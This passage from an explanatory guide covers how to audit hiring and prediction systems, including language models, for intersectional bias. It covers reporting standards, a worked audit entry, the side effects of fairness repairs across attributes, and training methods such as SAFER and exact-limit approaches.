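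Wilson and Caliskan warn that removing names, another obvious remedy, leaves other words that can reveal identity. They cite research in which words such as "cared" and "volunteered" were more common in women's résumés, and "repaired" and "competed" in men's. An auditor can test this by removing names from real résumés and checking whether scores still differ between groups with similar qualifications.

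Asking a model to reason before answering had no consistent benefit. Young and Matthews found that it changed overall pain ratings and opioid offers more than it did the differences between groups. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it reduced the difference in pain ratings between Black and white men when names signalled identity. With explicit labels, the gap in opioid offers between Black women and white men grew by 11 points, though this was not significant after correction.

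### Scoring open-ended answers

Many systems write text instead of accepting or rejecting people, so the auditor has to turn the text into something comparable, for example by counting words. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) compared letters that ChatGPT-5.0 wrote from 30 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender, using 4 summary measures and 28 categories of words. With 32 comparisons, false alarms are likely, so it is better to choose a few categories in advance.

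In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names associated with eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary contained three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. Separate software checked whether the résumé supported each factual sentence and scored the tone of the text. Average tone differed by less than 0.01 between groups on a scale from −1 to 1.

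They also measured word overlap, the number of distinct words two summaries share divided by the number that appear in either. If two summaries contain 80 distinct words between them and share 60, their overlap is 0.75. Because models can vary their wording even for the same name, the researchers subtracted the overlap between two runs with the same name from the overlap between runs with different names. The result was slightly below zero for every model, so changing the name altered the wording a little more than rerunning the model with the same name did.

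Finally, Nghiem and colleagues gave the summaries to a language model acting as a hiring judge. Changing the name on a résumé sometimes changed the decision, but the changes did not consistently favour one group. An auditor who compared only average selection rates would miss this instability. The auditor could detect it by reporting how often the decision changes when the name changes, and how often it changes when the name stays the same.

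## Reporting the results and checking a repair

A ratio of 0.60 could come from ten applicants or 10,000, and from one planned comparison or the most extreme of 9,120. Readers can't tell which unless the auditor gives them the details, and published studies often leave out even the uncertainty of group results. An audit report should include:

- the version of the system, the dates of the decisions, and whether the auditor pooled different jobs or employers
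- every group the auditor tested, with the number of people and the number selected
- every group the auditor left out, with its size and the reason
- the source of each attribute, how many people lack it and, for inferred attributes, the error rate in each intersectional group
- each group's rate and gap, with intervals
- the number of comparisons, including unpublished ones, and the correction for multiple testing
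- the smallest gap the auditor could expect to detect in each group

Very small groups raise a privacy problem. If a report shows that an employer rejected both applicants in a group of two, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result. The auditor can give a regulator the full table and merge such groups in the public version, as long as the report mentions the merger.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group with no significant gap as unresolved rather than cleared. If people suspect harm to a group that is too small to test, the paper suggests examining the decision process instead. An auditor can look at which inputs the system uses, how a protected attribute might affect them, and what the organization has done in the past.

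### A model entry

The entry below covers Black women among the employer's 1,000 applicants. It assumes the auditor made six comparisons: one for sex, one for race, and four that each compare one combination of sex and race with everyone else.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Group | Black women, chosen before the auditor saw the results |
| Source of race and sex | Applicants' own answers, none missing |
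| Size | 100 of 1,000 applicants |
| Selection rate | 30% (95% interval 21% to 39%) |
| Gap from all other applicants | 18.9 points lower (9 to 28) |
| Ratio to white men's rate, the highest | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.82) |
| p-value for the gap | 0.0006 after Bonferroni correction for six comparisons |
| Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection | About 18 points |
| Not tested | Combinations with age or disability, which the application form does not ask about |
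| Conclusion | The employer selected Black women at a lower rate than other applicants, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The data do not show applicants' qualifications, so the cause is unknown. |

The interval for the gap is far from zero, but the interval for the ratio extends just past 0.80, so the evidence that Black women have a lower selection rate is stronger than the evidence that their true ratio fails the four-fifths rule. The line on detection matters most when an audit finds no gap, because with this many applicants and comparisons, the auditor would miss a true gap of 10 points for Black women about three times in four.

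### Why a repair needs a full new audit

Suppose the employer responds to the gap between women and men by selecting 25 more white women. Women's selection rate rises from 44% to 49.6%, about the same as men's 49.5%. But the rate for white applicants rises to 52.4% while the rate for Black applicants stays at 40.8%, so the ratio by race falls from 0.83 to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. The ratio of Black women's selection rate to the highest group's also falls, from 0.60 to 0.54.

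*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls this kind of effect the debiasing paradox and gives an example in which being a woman and caring for children both reduce a person's salary. A repair based only on gender may there leave men who care for children worse off.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, measured how often repairs have such side effects. They tested 11 methods on five datasets covering income, reoffending, credit default and use of health care. Each dataset had two protected attributes, and they repaired one at a time while ignoring the other, which gave ten tasks. They tested each method on every task with four types of model and three fairness measures, for a total of 120 scenarios per method, and averaged the results for each scenario over 20 runs.

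The repairs reduced fairness on the ignored attribute in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. The average is less alarming than it sounds because it counts even tiny reductions, and a repair with no real effect on the ignored attribute would appear to reduce fairness about half the time. The share of scenarios with a large and statistically significant reduction is more informative, and it averaged 29.1%. The choice of method matters a great deal, since five methods caused such reductions in 40% to 69% of scenarios and five others in less than 5%.

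One of the harmful methods changes only borderline decisions, accepting members of the disadvantaged group and rejecting members of the other. If it targets sex, it accepts borderline white women and rejects borderline Black men, which widens the gap by race.

Chen, Sarro and colleagues also repaired models for both attributes together. Depending on the method, this narrowed the largest gap between intersectional groups in 6.7% to 98.3% of scenarios. They also compared the loss of precision and recall when repairing for one attribute and for two. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are right, and recall is the share of people with that outcome whom the model identifies. Both figures are averages over favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

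| Average change from the unrepaired model | One attribute | Two attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −2.1% | −2.4% |
| Precision | −2.3% | −2.4% |
| Recall | +1.3% | +0.5% |
| F1-score, which combines precision and recall | −0.8% | −1.7% |

Repairing a second attribute therefore reduced performance only slightly more on average, but some methods did much worse. Prejudice Remover, for example, lowered recall by 3.2% when it repaired one attribute and by 8.5% when it repaired two.

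### What later studies have added

Some newer methods have smaller side effects. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that several of them, including its own, worsened bias on the ignored attribute by no more than 5%, much less than two older methods did. Developers can check what a repair is designed to do before they use it. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for repair methods. The sheet distinguishes methods that handle combinations of attributes from those that handle several attributes separately. Even a repair designed for combinations needs a new audit, because its design does not guarantee its results.

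Side effects can occur in language models too. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models on 3,847 multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes, then tested them on nine attributes. Across all the test questions combined, accuracy rose for every attribute. But on ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, all three models became less accurate about physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 8B also became less accurate about disability and sexual orientation. A wrong guess lowers accuracy whichever group it favours, so these results don't show which groups the side effect harms. They are still a good reason to look beyond the average when checking a repair.

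### Separate and combined repairs in two hospitals

In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested whether repairing a model for combinations of protected attributes works better than repairing it for each attribute separately. The attributes were race, ethnicity and gender. Their models predicted which emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. One cohort covered 160,016 visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2019, and the other covered 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital in the summer of 2019.

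The researchers used two repairs. The first, multicalibration, corrected predictions that were too high or too low for a group. The second trained models to lower the highest rate of missed admissions in any group while keeping overall accuracy high, so a model could not improve its score by doing worse for groups with lower rates. The table gives averages across intersectional groups.

| Measure | No repair | Attributes separately | Combinations |
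|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Beth Israel | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Calibration error, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| Missed admissions, Beth Israel | 14.2% | 13.2% | 12.5% |

At Boston Children's, the combined repair reduced missed admissions from 10.8% to 10.2%. Overall performance barely changed. The models' scores for ranking admitted patients above discharged ones stayed within 0.01 of the original, where 1 is perfect. The main decline was at Boston Children's, where the repair for missed admissions lowered a summary of precision and recall from 0.67 to 0.64.

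Repairing combinations therefore helped, but the extra benefit was modest. At Beth Israel, it caught about seven more admissions per 1,000 than repairing the attributes separately. The evidence is also weak for the smallest groups. Lett and colleagues report a significant improvement for non-Hispanic American Indian or Alaska Native boys at Boston Children's, but the data contain only 11 admissions of American Indian or Alaska Native patients of either sex. The significance tests compare 100 random splits of the same records, so they cannot show that the benefit would extend to new patients.

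The models also learned from doctors' past decisions. At Beth Israel, 39% of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients'. If doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, a model with equal error rates would repeat those mistakes, and neither repair would reveal them.

### How a repair can fit noise

Suppose a system would select half of every group in the long run, but in the training data it happens to select only 3 of the 10 people in one group. A repair that raises the group's rate by 20 points makes the training data look fair. But among new applicants, the group's selection rate will be 70%, so the repair has created a gap. Auditors who check hundreds of small groups have many chances to make this mistake.

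*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses invented data, in which the true gaps are known, to demonstrate the problem. In the groups with the weakest evidence, each with about six qualified people, an ordinary penalty on gaps cut the average gap in true positive rates from 18.5 to 9.5 points on the training data. Among new people, the gap fell only from 20.0 to 16.3 points, less than half the improvement seen in training.

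The same caution applies to repairs of the data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias for Tabular Datasets with Multiple Protected Attributes*, Duong and Conrad (2024) chose records from three datasets to minimize measured discrimination, and reduced it by 28% on average. They acknowledge that such measures tend to overstate disparities across many small groups, so some of that reduction may have come from removing noise.

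### SAFER

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also introduces a training method called SAFER, which mainly penalizes gaps that the data support. It adapts the significant-excess score for use in training. In simplified form, it penalizes only the part of a group's gap above a threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the penalty for Black women would be 9.3 points in the full table and zero with a tenth of the data. During training, SAFER works as follows:

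1. It calculates each group's gap from a smoothed version of the model's decisions, because a computer cannot make gradual improvements to yes-or-no answers.
2. It measures the evidence for the gap by comparing how well the data fit two separate rates and how well they fit a single shared rate.
3. It adds the average penalty across groups to the model's prediction error. The developer chooses how much weight the penalty gets.
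4. It adds a very small penalty for every group, whatever the evidence, so that training does not stall once a gap gets close to the threshold.

SAFER treats the threshold as fixed at each step. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making a gap more uncertain instead of smaller.

The paper compares SAFER with six other methods on five datasets. The table shows the lowest prediction error each method achieved while cutting the average significant excess in true positive rates by at least half. The error is log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Of the other methods, the ordinary penalty came closest to SAFER on every dataset.

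| Dataset | SAFER | Ordinary penalty on gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit default | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER came first each time, but it led substantially only on Adult. The comparison also favours SAFER, because it trains on a measure close to the score used to judge the methods.

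With its evidence threshold, SAFER kept its error near 0.53 on German Credit, where almost no gaps are significant, even when the penalty had a large weight. Without the threshold, the error rose to 0.69, about what a model would get by giving everyone a 50% chance. Removing the threshold made no difference on COMPAS, and on Adult it mattered only when the penalty had a large weight. Smoothing the decisions contributed more than the threshold on those two datasets.

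The threshold therefore mainly protects against unnecessary repairs. In theory, it should also help when only some gaps have strong support, by concentrating the repair on those gaps. In the invented data, SAFER left an average significant excess of 2.3 points in the groups with the strongest evidence, compared with 4.7 points without the threshold, at similar prediction error. However, the differences between methods were not statistically significant. If every group has a well-supported gap, SAFER behaves much like an ordinary penalty.

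SAFER's main disadvantage is that it does very little for a small group with a real gap. In another test with invented data, a true gap of 15 points was significant in 9% of cases when a group had about 5 qualified people, in 52% when it had about 30, and in 95% when it had about 120. A developer who uses SAFER should therefore list the groups it left largely unrepaired and collect more data on them.

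### Training with exact limits

In their January 2026 paper, Němeček and colleagues set a limit on every group's size-weighted gap in false positive rates, instead of adding a penalty, and search for the most accurate model that meets it. A solver trains a model, finds a group over the limit, adds a rule for that group and repeats the process until it finds none. No run needed more than 47 rules, although some datasets have millions of possible groups. The loss of accuracy was modest, and negligible in some cases.

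An exact limit is easier to verify than a penalty, although it is guaranteed only on the training data. The experiments also used simple linear models and allowed up to four hours to train each one. SAFER works with neural networks but does not guarantee that any gap will fall below a given size.

Both methods give small groups less weight, for different reasons. SAFER discounts a gap because the evidence is weak, so the discount shrinks as the data grow. With 10,000 applicants and the same selection rates, the penalty for Black women would rise from 9.3 to 15.9 points. Their size-weighted score would stay at 0.017, because they would still be 10% of the applicants. SAFER is therefore better for protecting a small minority in a large dataset, while an exact limit suits a developer who must show that a simple model meets a fixed standard.

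### Checking who gained and who lost

A gap can close because the worse-off group does better, the better-off group does worse, or both. To find out which, the auditor should compare each group's rates before and after the repair. Suppose the employer selects 12 more of the 100 Black women and 12 fewer of the 400 white men. Black women's rate rises from 30% to 42%, and white men's falls from 50% to 47%. The gap narrows by 15 points, 12 from Black women's gain and 3 from white men's loss, even though the number of people affected is the same in each group.

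The auditor should run both versions of the system on the same new applicants, because this makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the selection rate for 100 Black women rises from 30% to 42%, with 15 changing from rejected to selected and 3 changing the other way. The p-value for the rise is about 0.008. If the auditor instead ran each version on a separate set of 100 Black women and found the same two rates, the p-value would be about 0.07.

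*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports before-and-after comparisons for eight repair methods. The researchers tested the seven methods that could handle two attributes at once on 12 tasks with four intersectional groups each, which gave 84 combinations of method and task. They ranked the groups by how often their members had the favourable outcome in the training data.

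| Group | Selection rate rose significantly | Selection rate fell significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Most favoured | 15 cases | 41 cases |
| Second | 23 | 25 |
| Third | 38 | 12 |
| Least favoured | 57 | 4 |

The repairs mostly helped the worse-off groups at the expense of the most favoured one. Chen, Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of image and language models, in which repairs often harmed the better-off groups without helping anyone. An auditor should therefore check each repair instead of assuming either pattern.

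Selection rates alone do not show whether the additional people selected were qualified. For the least favoured group, the true positive rate rose in 43 cases and the false positive rate in 55, so the repairs often selected more unqualified people as well as more qualified ones. A false positive may benefit someone who gets a job, but it can harm a borrower who cannot repay a loan.

Chen, Li and colleagues also applied one method only to the two less favoured groups, leaving the other decisions unchanged. This preserved those groups' gains and avoided most of the losses for the others, with similar accuracy. The average selection rate rose by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when they applied the method to everyone, so an employer would need more vacancies. It also often left wider gaps than applying the method to everyone.

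This approach may be unlawful in hiring, because it treats people differently by race or sex. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991, for example, prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs on those grounds. An employer could instead look for the input that causes the gap and replace it for everyone, then audit the new version on every attribute and combination.
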